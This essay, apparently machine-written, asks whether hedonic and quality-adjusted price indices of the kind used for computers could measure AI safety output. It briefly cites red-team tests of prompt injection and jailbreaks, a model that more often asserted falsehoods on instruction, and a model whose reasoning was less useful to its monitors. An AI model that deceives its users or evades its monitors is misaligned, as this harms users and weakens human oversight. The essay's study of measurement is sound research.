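# Quality-adjusted and hedonic indices as a measure of AI safety output

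## Why safety output is hard to count

A quality-adjusted index measures the price or output of a good after allowing for changes in what the good can do. Statistical agencies compile such indices for products like televisions and refrigerators because manufacturers keep replacing old versions with better ones. A common technique, the hedonic method, uses statistics to estimate how much each feature adds to a product's price. AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, whether through their own errors and aims or through human misuse. It has no standard index of this kind, so people who pay for safety work have no standard way to measure how much safety their money has bought.

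The denominator of "safety per dollar" is easier to measure than the numerator, because spending on salaries and computing time is recorded. The numerator is safety output, meaning how much safety work improves the safety properties of AI systems. In one year a team might publish ten papers, patch a filter, teach a model to refuse a new class of requests and make another model harder to trick. These outputs have no common unit, and even outputs of the same kind can differ widely in their effects. A paper may change no system, and a patch may close a hole that thousands of people were using or one that nobody had found.

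An ideal unit of safety output would be the reduction in hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures safety knowledge this way in a model of a lab that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. In his scenario, the final model's unprotected hazard is about 57 times the level a regulator permits, so the lab has to halve it about 5.8 times, and each halving takes 2.9 months with all its computing power on safety research. If those figures were measurements, we could calculate safety per dollar by simple division. But Gan fitted them to the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and he says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. In a related model,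 *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), knowledge that arrives early protects against more of the hazard still to come, so the value of a finding also depends on when it arrives.

Existing data measure safety output only indirectly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that most current data come from capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and that these may not show whether automated research speeds up capabilities more than safety. Their proposed metrics include how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert human control. But researchers' time is an input, and a low count of incidents can mean either that systems are safe or that detection is poor.

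Safety benchmarks come closer, but their scores are not quantities of safety either. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 percent reduce safety to a pass rate, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. They note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm, partly because some harmful requests are far more common than others. They suggest multiplying the share of each kind of request that gets through by how often people make such requests in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. The paper estimates that these make up 0.05 and 5.93 percent of queries, so the formula gives one unrefused self-harm request in about 90,000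 queries and one unrefused request for sexual content in about 110. The paper prints a lower frequency for sexual content than its own inputs give. The formula also leaves out severity, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of it.

### How economists count goods that change

Economists had the same problem with computers. In *Performance Measures for Computers*, Triplett imagines an economy that makes three UNIVAC machines in 1952 at $400,000 each and ten of a newer model in 1955 at $600,000 each. The number of machines grows 3.3-fold and spending grows fivefold. Neither figure measures the growth of output, because the newer machine does more than the old one and part of its higher price pays for the difference.

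To separate the two, economists use a price index, which tracks how the prices of a group of products change over time. Dividing spending by a price index, which is called deflation, leaves the change in quantity. *Estimating Methods* (2023), a Bureau of Economic Analysis handbook for the US national accounts, gives an example. If spending on an item is $14 and its price index is 112, against 100 in the reference year, the quantity is worth $12.50 in reference-year prices. A series of such quantities, scaled so that one year equals 100, is a quantity index.

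Deflation works only if the price index follows the price of the same thing from year to year, so the index must account for changes in quality. A characteristic is a measurable property of a product that may affect its value, such as a computer's memory or a shirt's sleeves. Quality adjustment removes the part of a price change that is due to a change in characteristics.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* (consumer price index) gives the example of a short-sleeved, cotton-blend shirt, priced at $20, that disappears from a shop. The Bureau's data collector replaces it with a long-sleeved, pure cotton shirt at $30. If a comparison of many shirts and their prices shows that long sleeves and pure cotton together add about 49 percent to a shirt's price, the old shirt would have sold for $29.84 with those features. The index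 therefore counts 16 cents of the $10 difference as a price increase and the other $9.84 as an improvement in quality.

Triplett's computer example works the same way. A new machine with 1.5 times the performance of a UNIVAC is not necessarily worth 1.5 UNIVACs, because buyers may not be willing to pay 50 percent more for 50 percent more performance. Triplett therefore uses what the market pays for performance. If one extra unit of performance adds 70 percent to the price, the new machine is worth 1.35 old ones, prices have risen by 11 percent, and output has grown 4.5-fold. (Triplett's own table has 4.6, because he deflates the percentage increase instead of the ratio.) If the new machine had 1.8 times the performance, prices would have fallen by 4 percent and output would have grown about 5.2-fold. A safety benchmark score at best measures performance, like the 1.5 or the 1.8, and doesn't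 show how much buyers would pay for it, as the 70 percent does.

Official statisticians adjust for quality in only some categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists hedonic adjustments for men's shirts, televisions and refrigerators, but no quality adjustment for physicians' services, hospital services or day care. Matsumoto and Stockburger (2025), in *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes*, explain that the relevant characteristics are hard to measure in some categories, and that medical prices may turn out to fall over time once researchers account for better health outcomes. Safety seems more like hospital care than like shirts, because much of its value lies in harm that did not happen.

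### Four safety properties

Robustness is how far a model's safe behaviour persists when inputs are unusual or hostile. For example, a robust assistant carries on with its task after reading a web page on which someone has hidden a command to forward the user's emails. Testers plant such commands, an attack known as prompt injection, and count how often the model obeys. They also test long conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports tests in which another Claude model played users who steered the conversation step by step toward something harmful. On suicide and self-harm, the model responded safely to 99.3 percent of single risky prompts but behaved appropriately throughout only 60 percent of the long conversations, give or take 14 points. Part of that gap is due to stricter marking, because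 one lapse fails a whole conversation.

Honesty is how closely a model's statements match what it has reason to believe. A coding assistant that has not run the tests should say so rather than report that they passed. One way to test honesty is to instruct a model to assert something it knows is false. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models when it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. Benchmarks often measure truthfulness instead, which is whether the statements are correct, but a model can be honest and wrong. On factual questions without reference material, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

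Refusal accuracy means refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. For instance, a model should decline to explain how to make a nerve agent but explain how a hospital treats exposure to one. The two error rates are how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The second error, called over-refusal, often happens because a request's wording resembles something harmful. Anthropic tests for each error with a separate set of prompts, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. It ran both sets with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in Anthropic's consumer app.

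| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely, bare model | Harmless prompts refused, bare model | Harmful prompts handled safely, in the app | Harmless prompts refused, in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | not available | not available |

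As a bare model, Fable 5.1 has the worst score on harmful prompts and the best on harmless ones. It scores 2.42 points lower than Mythos 5 on harmful prompts and 0.03 points higher on harmless ones, so it comes out ahead only if a point on harmless prompts counts for more than about 80 points on harmful ones. That weighting could be reasonable, because harmless requests may well outnumber harmful ones by more than 80 to 1 in ordinary use. In the app, the trade-off nearly disappears, because Fable 5.1 matches Fable 5 on harmful prompts, within the margin of error, and refuses fewer harmless ones.

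Reducing one of the two errors often increases the other. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. A model can still improve on both at once, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports for GPT-6 Astra.

Misuse resistance is how hard it is for a determined person to get harmful help from a model with its safeguards in place. Even if that person splits an attack into innocent-looking pieces and asks for them one at a time, a resistant system does not provide everything needed for a working attack. Companies hire outside testers to attempt this. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to obtain programs that exploit known security flaws. It got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions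 the testers did get one, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. How much of those four exploits to attribute to Fable 5.1 is a matter of judgement that a pass rate does not capture.

These properties overlap. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This score could go under robustness because the inputs are hostile, under refusal accuracy because it is a refusal rate, or under misuse resistance because an attacker could use the help requested. An index that enters it under all three counts one improvement three times. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the score has to be reported alongside the over-refusal rate.

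Scores also depend on which parts of the system the tester turns on. In Anthropic's tests, which left out the extra safeguards it applies in production, Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent of harmless prompts. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions, though these were different questions from Anthropic's. Vals AI then published two sets of scores for the model, one that included answers from a fallback model and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

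The properties also do not reliably improve together. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model to date on one outside test of prompt injection, but it was less honest under pressure than other recent models. Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, but its written reasoning is less useful to the systems that monitor it for misbehaviour. Whether either model is safer overall depends on how much each property counts.

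### The four parts of an adjusted index

Any adjusted index needs measured characteristics, a weight for each, a formula that combines them, and a way to link one period to the next. For safety, the characteristics would be scores like those above, each tied to a stated set of prompts and model configuration.

Even for fruit, the measured change in quantity depends on the weights, and different weights can give different correct answers. In an example from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, shoppers buy 10 apples and 30 oranges in one year and 20 of each in the next, so the count is 40 both times. The quantity of fruit rises by 20 percent at first-year prices, when an apple cost twice as much as an orange, and by 6 percent at second-year prices, when an apple cost only a quarter more.

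The Bureau combines the two results by taking their geometric mean, which gives 12.7 percent. Matsumoto and Stockburger note that the same price changes can yield a range of inflation rates, depending on the formula. For safety scores, the choice of formula is partly moral, because it determines whether strong honesty can make up for weak misuse resistance. It can in a simple average, but not in an index equal to the lowest of the four scores.

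National accounts link periods by comparing each year with the one before and multiplying the changes together. In AI safety, the tests change along with the products. Between reports, Anthropic dropped two tasks from an automated attack test, added seven, and reran the older models on the new version. Without those reruns, a higher score could simply mean that the test had become easier.

The measured price of computers fell by about 17.5 percent a year from 1959 to 2002, and market prices supplied the weights for features such as speed and memory. Buyers chose among many models, so price differences between models reflected how much buyers valued differences in those features. An extra point of honesty has no market price, so a safety index needs another source of weights.

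## How computer prices are adjusted for quality

Once someone has put a value on performance, adjusting the price of a computer takes one division. In Triplett's UNIVAC example, at a premium of 70 percent per unit of performance, the new $600,000 machine would have cost $540,000 in 1952, so prices rose by a factor of 600/540, or 1.11. Counting machines confirms that output grew to 4.5 times its original level, because ten new machines worth 1.35 UNIVACs each equal 13.5 UNIVACs, compared with the original three.

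The premium matters as much here as the measurement of performance. The table below keeps performance at 1.5 and changes only the premium.

| Premium per unit of performance | One new machine equals | Change in price | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 UNIVACs | +50% | 3.3-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.15 UNIVACs | +30% | 3.8-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 UNIVACs | +11% | 4.5-fold |
| 1.0 | 1.50 UNIVACs | 0% | 5.0-fold |

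Even with a perfect measure of performance, it would still be unclear which row to use. The last row is not necessarily the right one, because buyers may not value computers in proportion to their performance, and costs may not rise in proportion either. According to Grosch's Law, an old rule of thumb that Triplett cites, the cost of a computer centre rises more slowly than its computing power.

If both machines were on sale at the same time, the difference between their prices would be a rough estimate of what the extra performance is worth. But it would be accurate only for buyers who were undecided between the two. Some high-end users would have paid far more for the better machine, and some low-end users would not have paid the difference. The two machines may also differ in other ways that affect their prices. Economists get a better estimate from many models, because they can separate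 the effects of several characteristics.

### The hedonic regression

A hedonic regression fits product prices to characteristics and gives each characteristic an implicit price, which is how much the product's price changes when that characteristic increases by one unit and the others stay the same. In a 1986 essay in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Survey of Current Business*, Triplett compares this to a shop that sells groceries only in preloaded carts, with one price per cart. Suppose a cart with two cartons of milk and one loaf of bread costs $7, and a cart with one carton and two loaves costs $8. Then the implicit prices are $2 for a carton of milk and $3 for a loaf of bread. A computer is a similar bundle of speed, memory and other features. Real prices never fit exactly, so the regression finds the implicit prices that best fit the prices of all the computer models.

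The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, by the economist Michael Holdway, presents a hedonic regression for 685 desktop computers on sale in June 1999. Its 23 variables account for about 96 percent of the variation in price. An extra megahertz of processor speed added $3.53 to the price, an extra megabyte of memory $1.69, and a three-year on-site warranty $155.62.

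Holdway then applies the result to a computer that sells for $1,500. The manufacturer raises its memory from 32 to 64 megabytes and keeps the price the same. At the unrounded implicit price of $1.686 per megabyte, the extra 32 megabytes are worth $53.95. The Bureau subtracts that amount from the new price and records a fall of 3.6 percent, where a direct comparison would have shown no change. The Bureau uses the regression this way when the manufacturer cannot say how much the improvement cost to make. The prices in the index still come from manufacturers.

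Holdway's regression covers a single month. To follow prices over several years, economists add a term for each year, usually in a logarithmic equation like this one:

ln Pᵢₜ = a + b₁ ln z₁ᵢₜ + b₂ ln z₂ᵢₜ + … + bₖ ln zₖᵢₜ + dₜ + uᵢₜ

Here Pᵢₜ is the price of model i in year t, and z₁ to zₖ are the amounts of its k characteristics. Each of the weights b₁ to bₖ is the percentage by which the price rises when a model has 1 percent more of the corresponding characteristic. The term uᵢₜ is the part of the model's price that the equation doesn't explain. The term dₜ is the same for every model sold in year t and is zero in the first year. It therefore measures the change in price since the first year that isn't due to changes in the measured characteristics, and 100 × exp(dₜ) is a price index. If dₜ is −0.746, the index is 47.4, so a computer with given characteristics costs less than half of what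 it did in the first year.

Economists also have to decide how many years of data to put into one regression. *Computer Processors and Peripherals* (Gordon, 1990) describes the two extremes. One regression for the whole period uses all the data, but it keeps every weight fixed even if the market has changed. A separate regression for each pair of neighbouring years lets the weights change, but the samples can be so small that the weights fluctuate and sometimes change sign.

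A rolling window is a compromise. The economist fits the equation to, say, three years of data, moves the window forward a year, refits the equation, and adds the latest year's price change to the index. Gordon similarly recommends starting with many short, overlapping periods and merging them into longer ones where a statistical test shows no sign that the weights have changed.

### What matched-model indices miss

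Statistical agencies traditionally used a simpler method, the matched-model index, which compares only products on sale in both periods, so any difference in price must be a real price change. This method appeals to people who distrust weights for product characteristics, because it needs none, but it works badly when most of the improvement comes from new products.

Suppose model A costs $1,000 in the first year. In the second year it still costs $1,000, but model B appears at the same price and is worth 1.5 times as much as model A. In the third year only B is sold, still at $1,000. A matched-model index compares A with A from the first year to the second, and B with B from the second to the third, and shows no change either time. Yet $1,000 now buys 1.5 times as much computer as it did in the first year, so the price of a given amount of computer has fallen by a third.

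This would not happen if sellers cut the price of A as soon as B came out, because the index would record the cut. But many old models disappear before their prices have fallen far enough. In *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, Pakes (2003) calls this a selection problem. The models that disappear tend to be those whose market value has fallen most, so the average mainly covers models that have held their value. On average, 85 percent of the personal computers in the market he studied disappeared each year. From 1995 to 1999, his hedonic index fell by 15 to 19 percent a year, while the matched-model indices hardly changed.

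If the statistician matches only identical models, most of the market drops out of the comparison, but accepting nearly identical models means counting small improvements as no change. Holdway reports that a desktop computer in the producer price index lasted about three months before a change in its specification ended the match.

### The indices of 1986 and the record since

For more than two decades, the US national accounts assumed that computer prices did not change. The Bureau of Economic Analysis dropped that assumption in December 1985, when it adopted price indices it had developed with economists at IBM. According to Triplett, these were the first hedonic computer price indices in any country's official statistics.

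Rosanne Cole and five IBM colleagues described the work in the same 1986 issue of the Bureau of Economic Analysis journal. They ran separate regressions for processors, disk drives, printers and displays from 1972 to 1984. The processor regression covered 67 models from four manufacturers and used two main characteristics, speed and memory capacity. In their preferred version, the weight on speed was 0.78 and the weight on memory 0.22. A processor with twice the speed and the same memory therefore cost about 72 percent more. Doubling only the memory added about 16 percent, and doubling both doubled the price.

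The IBM team then calculated four indices for each kind of equipment. The first used only matched models. The second, called the composite, used matched models where they existed and the regression's estimates of the prices of missing models. The third priced the characteristics directly, as if each were sold separately. The fourth was taken directly from the year terms in the regression. The table shows the average change in price per year from 1972 to 1984.

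| Equipment | Matched models | Composite | Characteristics | Year terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | −8.5% | −17.8% | −17.6% | −19.2% |
| Disk drives | −6.9% | −12.6% | −12.6% | −16.9% |
| Printers | −3.5% | −13.7% | −10.4% | −15.5% |
| Displays | −1.3% | −7.3% | −7.7% | −7.3% |

The three hedonic methods give results much closer to each other than to the matched-model index. Over the twelve years, the price of a processor fell to about 34 percent of its starting level in the matched-model index and to about 9 percent in the composite. For printers, most of the difference arose between 1982 and 1984, when cheap serial printers, which print one character at a time, entered the market in large numbers. In those two years, the composite fell by 73 percent and the matched-model index by 10 percent.

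The IBM team also found direct evidence that the prices of old models do not adjust at once. In 1979, some manufacturers began to use 64-kilobit memory chips, while others still sold processors with 2- or 4-kilobit chips. For the same speed and memory, the older designs cost about 2.3 times as much. The gap had closed by 1982. An ordinary hedonic regression assumes that equally good machines sell for about the same price, so the team added terms for each generation of technology.

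The Bureau later extended its series back to 1959. From then until 2002, prices for computers and peripheral equipment together fell 17.5 percent a year, or by a factor of nearly 3,900 overall. The annual rate of decline ranged from 22.1 percent in the 1960s to 11.4 percent between 1987 and 1995. Gordon, who used other data and included minicomputers, found that prices fell 21.8 percent a year between 1951 and 1984.

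Adjusting for quality can change whether output appears to have risen or fallen. Between 2000 and 2002, American spending on computers and peripheral equipment fell by 20 percent, but the price index fell by about 30 percent, so the measured quantity of equipment rose by 15 percent. A safety budget could likewise understate growth in safety output, or overstate it if each improvement became more expensive to achieve.

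### Speed was already an index

The IBM regression used computer prices to estimate how much speed was worth in the market compared with memory. Before running it, someone had to reduce speed to a single number. A computer carries out many kinds of instruction, such as additions, multiplications and logical comparisons, and takes a different time for each, so Triplett calls speed a vector, meaning a list of numbers.

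Early studies measured a computer's speed by the time it took to execute a single instruction, usually an addition or a multiplication. This figure was easy to find but not very representative. In the programs that analysts examined, additions made up 13 to 25 percent of all instructions and multiplications about 5 or 6 percent. Logical and miscellaneous instructions were the largest group, but they were hard to measure at the time.

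A weighted instruction mix is more representative. Engineers count how often each instruction occurs in real programs and use these frequencies to average the execution times. The choice of programs can change which machine is faster. For example, suppose machine A takes 1 microsecond for a logical instruction and 10 for a multiplication, while machine B takes 1.5 and 5. In office programs with 5 percent multiplications, A averages 1.45 microseconds per instruction and B averages 1.675, so A is faster. In scientific programs with 20 percent multiplications, A averages 2.8 and B averages 2.2, so B is faster. Both results are correct, and measuring the machines alone cannot determine which one to use.

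The best-known measure of this kind is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. It too depends on a mix of jobs, although it sounds like a physical quantity. People in the industry traced it to a set of programs called IBM Job Mix 5, whose instructions nobody had fully documented. That set probably grew out of an older one, the Gibson mix, whose only published documentation was an article in Japanese. So the speed measure used in the 1986 indices contained weights that an outsider could not fully check.

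MIPS ratings were also hard to compare across machine designs, because a processor may execute more instructions per second but need more of them to finish the same job. Triplett cites an estimate that this caused errors of 10 to 30 percent between designs. The IBM economists explained how to correct for this by dividing a processor's rating by the relative number of instructions it needs. A 2 MIPS processor that needs 1.5 times as many instructions as the reference machine counts as 1.33 MIPS. But the economists could not be sure that other manufacturers' published ratings were comparable, so they limited their sample to IBM and IBM-compatible processors.

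Another difficulty is that the mix of jobs computers do changes over time. The economist Kenneth Knight built separate measures for scientific and commercial computing, based on the instructions each kind of program used. He then combined speed and memory in a formula with some arbitrary parameters. His updated figures run through 1979 but keep the weights of 1963. Fixed weights ensure that the index changes only when the machines do, but they also mean that Knight's index rated the computers of 1979 by how well they did the work of 1963.

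A benchmark times whole jobs instead of counting instructions. SYSmark 2002, a benchmark for personal computers, timed tasks such as a "replace all" command in Microsoft Word. It gave one score for office work and one for internet content and combined them with equal weight. Its competitor Winstone published separate scores and left the weighting to the user. Both were closer to what buyers wanted than clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. Yet most economists who studied personal computers used clock speed because they could get it. Holdway warns that one processor can significantly outperform another with the same clock speed.

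The one direct comparison that Triplett reports is reassuring about the reliability of the official price record. Paul Chwelos calculated two price indices for laptops, one using benchmark scores and the other using technical specifications such as clock speed. The benchmark index fell by 39.6 percent a year and the specification index by 39.3 percent. Triplett notes that Chwelos had unusually detailed specifications, including the generation of each chip, and that simpler regressions might not do as well.

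He also says that leaving out a characteristic correlated with one in the regression does no harm only if the two improve at the same rate. Safety properties can fail this condition, as honesty and resistance to prompt injection did in Mythos 5.1.

Instruction mixes are still the closest thing in computing to a safety index, because their weights came from counting how often people used each instruction rather than from a market. Yu and colleagues weight harmful requests by frequency in much the same way. Counting was enough for computers because every instruction takes time, and a microsecond saved is equally useful whichever instruction it comes from. Harmful answers also differ in severity, so their weights cannot be based on frequency alone.

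### What an implicit price means

An implicit price can be read as the value of a characteristic only under certain conditions, which Rosen (1974) worked out in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*. In his model, many buyers and sellers compete, and none can influence prices. Each buyer has a maximum price they would pay for each combination of characteristics, and each seller has a minimum price they would accept for it. Buyers choose the product that suits them best at market prices, and sellers design the product that earns them the most.

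For each product sold, the implicit price of memory then equals both what the buyer would pay for slightly more memory and what the seller would have to spend to add it. But this holds only for a small change, and only for the people who trade that product. If a computer with 64 megabytes costs $54 more than one with 32, people who buy the larger one value the extra memory at $54 or more, and people who buy the smaller one value it at $54 or less. We cannot tell from the price how much more or less.

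Rosen concluded that implicit prices reveal little about the demand and supply behind them, with two exceptions. If all sellers have the same costs, the pattern of prices across products shows those costs. If all buyers have the same income and tastes, the pattern shows what they are willing to pay. Otherwise, economists need separate information about buyers and sellers, such as incomes and production methods, and must do a second round of estimation.

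Rosen also assumes that buyers cannot take products apart and recombine them. He points out that two 6-foot cars are no substitute for a 12-foot car, because nobody can drive both at once. An extra unit of a characteristic can therefore have a different price in a small bundle than in a large one, so a single weight for all products is only an approximation.

Pakes drops the assumption that sellers have no influence over prices. Companies that develop new products usually charge more than the cost of making one more unit, because they have to recover their development costs. The price of a computer is its production cost plus a mark-up that depends on which competing products are on sale. If a rival brings out a faster chip, the implicit price of speed can fall even though buyers value speed as much as before and it costs the same to produce. A useful characteristic can even have a negative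 coefficient when the regression is done correctly. Pakes concludes that the coefficients have no obvious economic meaning of their own.

He argues that a price index can still work without one. Suppose a family buys a computer for $1,500, and a year later the regression puts the price of the same bundle of characteristics at $1,200. If we took $300 from the family, it could still buy the same computer and everything else it bought before, and it might do better by choosing a new model. The year's changes are therefore worth at least $300 to the family, so the hedonic index gives an upper bound on the rise in the cost of living, or a lower bound on the fall. The argument requires that the old bundle, or something close to it, is still available.

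This difference between Rosen and Pakes matters for any attempt to copy the method. A price index needs only the regression's predictions of what whole products would cost, and those can be good even if the individual coefficients mean nothing. A safety index would use the coefficients as weights for honesty, robustness and other qualities, so it would need the more demanding interpretation, in which each coefficient measures a quality's value. Even then, it would be the value to the people in the market. And when the law requires a feature, such as smog control in cars, its implicit price may reflect only what it costs to make.

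The coefficient on one characteristic can also reflect the value of others. In his 1986 essay for the Bureau of Economic Analysis, Triplett mentions a study of refrigerators in which the number of ice-cube trays was one of the best predictors of price. The implicit price of a tray was far higher than its price in a shop, because better refrigerators came with more trays and the study had not measured the features that made them better. An index with this weight would have recorded a large improvement whenever a manufacturer added a few trays to the same refrigerator. Triplett's remedy is to choose characteristics that buyers use and that take resources to produce, rather than those that best predict the price. A safety index could have the same problem if it included a test that correlates with safe behaviour among today's models but that an unsafe model could easily pass.

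### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint about hedonic adjustment is that it makes prices fall too fast, and so makes the economy look more productive than it is. Feenstra and Knittel (2009) review the earlier debate in *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*. In 1999, Triplett examined several suggested reasons for thinking the complaint was right and found most of them unpersuasive. In 2000, Landefeld and Grimm showed that the official adjustments closely matched those in academic studies. This answers the charge that the agencies' methods gave unusual results, but the academic studies could contain the same error.

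Feenstra and Knittel suggest a new reason why a price index may overstate improvements in computers. People keep a computer for several years and know that future software will need more memory and speed, so they buy more than they can use at first. An index that counts all of this capacity in the year of purchase overstates what the computer does for its owner that year.

To test this, they combined monthly prices of desktop computers from 1997 to 2001 with records of purchases by the University of California, Davis, over about the same period. They used the purchases to estimate how useful each characteristic was with the software of the day. Before 2000, the official method generally overstated the fall in prices. By the end of 2001, it closely matched their own index, depending on the starting month. So the bias seems real but temporary, although the evidence comes from one university's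 purchases.

Missing characteristics cause the opposite problem. In a catalogue from the computer maker Dell, Triplett found many features that most regressions leave out, including the speed of the hard drive, the quality of the speakers and much of the software. Some changes are also hard to classify. Triplett asks, for example, whether it was an improvement when Dell went from offering a year of free internet access from one provider to offering six months with a choice of three.

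He concludes that missing characteristics mostly hide improvements, so prices have fallen more than the measurements show. Benkard and Bajari (2003) likewise argue in *Hedonic Price Indexes with Unobserved Product Characteristics, and Application to PC's* that characteristics missing from the data can push the index upward. We could not assume that a safety index would err in the same direction. Computer makers had good reason to improve features that statisticians did not measure, because buyers could see them. A developer whose safety score leaves out some property may let that property get worse.

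Other criticisms concern the data and the work involved. The IBM team used list prices for single machines, although discounts were common, and called this a serious limitation. Holdway's regressions took about two weeks of data entry and two of analysis, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics could update its desktop database only once a quarter. Pakes supports hedonic indices in general, but in his study of personal computers, the version the Bureau used for consumer prices performed poorly. Hulten, in *Price Hedonics*, recalls that quality adjustment was once compared to house-to-house combat, but he still considers the hedonic method the best hope of dealing with the bias from new products.

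The criticism with the least satisfactory answer is that computers have become useful for things they could not do before. Triplett's example is the flow of air over a solid surface. The equations for it are more than 150 years old, but nobody could solve them well enough to use them in aircraft design until computers became faster. Simulations have now largely replaced wind tunnel tests. A benchmark can measure how much faster a new machine does a job than an older one did, but it cannot measure the improvement when no older machine could do the job.

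## Quality-adjusted prices for AI models

AI companies now sell a product that changes as fast as computers did. Customers reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send it text and receive an answer. They pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and most sellers publish prices per million tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applied the hedonic method to these prices. It is the existing work most similar to a safety index, because it measures quality by benchmark scores instead of specifications such as megabytes.

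New models often cost about as much as the models they surpass, and sellers seldom cut the prices of the old ones. A matched-model index therefore misses most of the improvement, as it did with computers.

### One scale from 64 benchmarks

Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. Most come from pricing pages saved by the Internet Archive. Each price is an average that gives input tokens three times the weight of output tokens, so a model priced at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens counts as $2 per million.

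The quality data are 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks, and 500 of those models also have prices. No benchmark covers every model, and tests fall out of use once most models do well on them. Zhu therefore estimated a single capability number for each model, using a method from educational testing that puts students who sat different exams on one scale:

logit(sₘₖ) = aₖ(θₘ − dₖ) + εₘₖ

Here sₘₖ is model m's score on benchmark k as a share of the maximum, and logit(s) means ln(s/(1 − s)). The model's capability is θₘ, the benchmark's difficulty is dₖ, and aₖ measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The term εₘₖ is the part of the score that the equation doesn't explain.

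To fix the scale, Zhu gave GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, a difficulty of 0 and an aₖ of 1. A model with a capability of 0 should then score 50 percent on it, and models at 1, 2 and 3 should score 73, 88 and 95 percent. Under the formula, these steps in capability are equal, although the gains in score shrink from 23 points to 15 and then 7. A different formula would space the same models differently.

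Ten benchmarks, each with scores from at least ten older and ten newer models, serve as anchors linking models that have no tests in common. Zhu fitted the anchors first and placed everything else relative to them, so a fault in an anchor affects the whole scale.

The capability numbers are estimates, and some are much less certain than others. Zhu compared three ways of handling this uncertainty. The simplest treats each estimate as exact. Regression calibration pulls uncertain estimates toward the average for models that entered the market in the same month. The method of plausible values draws 20 possible capabilities for each model, repeats the calculation with each draw and combines the results. Zhu committed to plausible values before seeing the results. This choice is cautious because the draws don't use price data and so understate how strongly price depends on capability.

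### From capability to a price index

The price regression has the same form as the one for computers, with capability as its only characteristic:

ln pₑₜ = α + βθₑ + δₜ + uₑₜ

Here pₑₜ is the price of listing e in month t, where a listing is one model offered by one provider. The coefficient β measures how steeply prices rise with capability, and δₜ tracks the price of a given level of capability over time. Zhu refitted the equation in rolling 13-month windows because β changes as the market develops.

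Within each window, the monthly change in the index splits exactly into two parts:

δₜ − δₜ₋₁ = (change in average log price) − β × (change in average capability)

The price term is the change in the average price of the models for sale. The quality term is the change in their average capability, valued at the market rate for capability.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the price term was +0.07 a year in logs, so the average model on sale became slightly more expensive. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations, which lowered the hedonic index by 0.58 a year. The index therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. The matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year, or 7 percent. According to Zhu, the US consumer price index uses matched models for software, so it would miss most of a decline like this.

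The entire hedonic decline comes from the quality term, and most of it happened in a few months. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when new models included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini (February) and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano (September). Listings already on sale moved the log index by no more than 0.002 in either month. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, so the annual rate is a poor guide to later years.

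The first version of Zhu's paper included August 2026 and reported a decline of 0.73 a year. August was the only month with prices from live web pages, and almost all the listings in the data changed when the source did. But the 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero. Zhu concluded that the apparent fall came from the change of source and ended the period in July. Zhu made this decision after seeing the result, but the evidence for it is strong.

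Customers care more about the price of finished work than the price of a token. To estimate the price of finished work, Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it needed for a fixed set of tasks. Three versions of the index gave annual changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and every interval included zero, so the data don't establish a decline in the price per completed task. The main weakness is that Zhu had token counts from only a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to all earlier months. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the cost of using AI may rise while token prices fall.

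### The same ranking, a different index

Zhu also checked whether the capability scale was sound enough to support a price index. One threat is contamination, where benchmark questions end up in a model's training data. A contaminated model scores higher on that benchmark than expected from its results on other tests.

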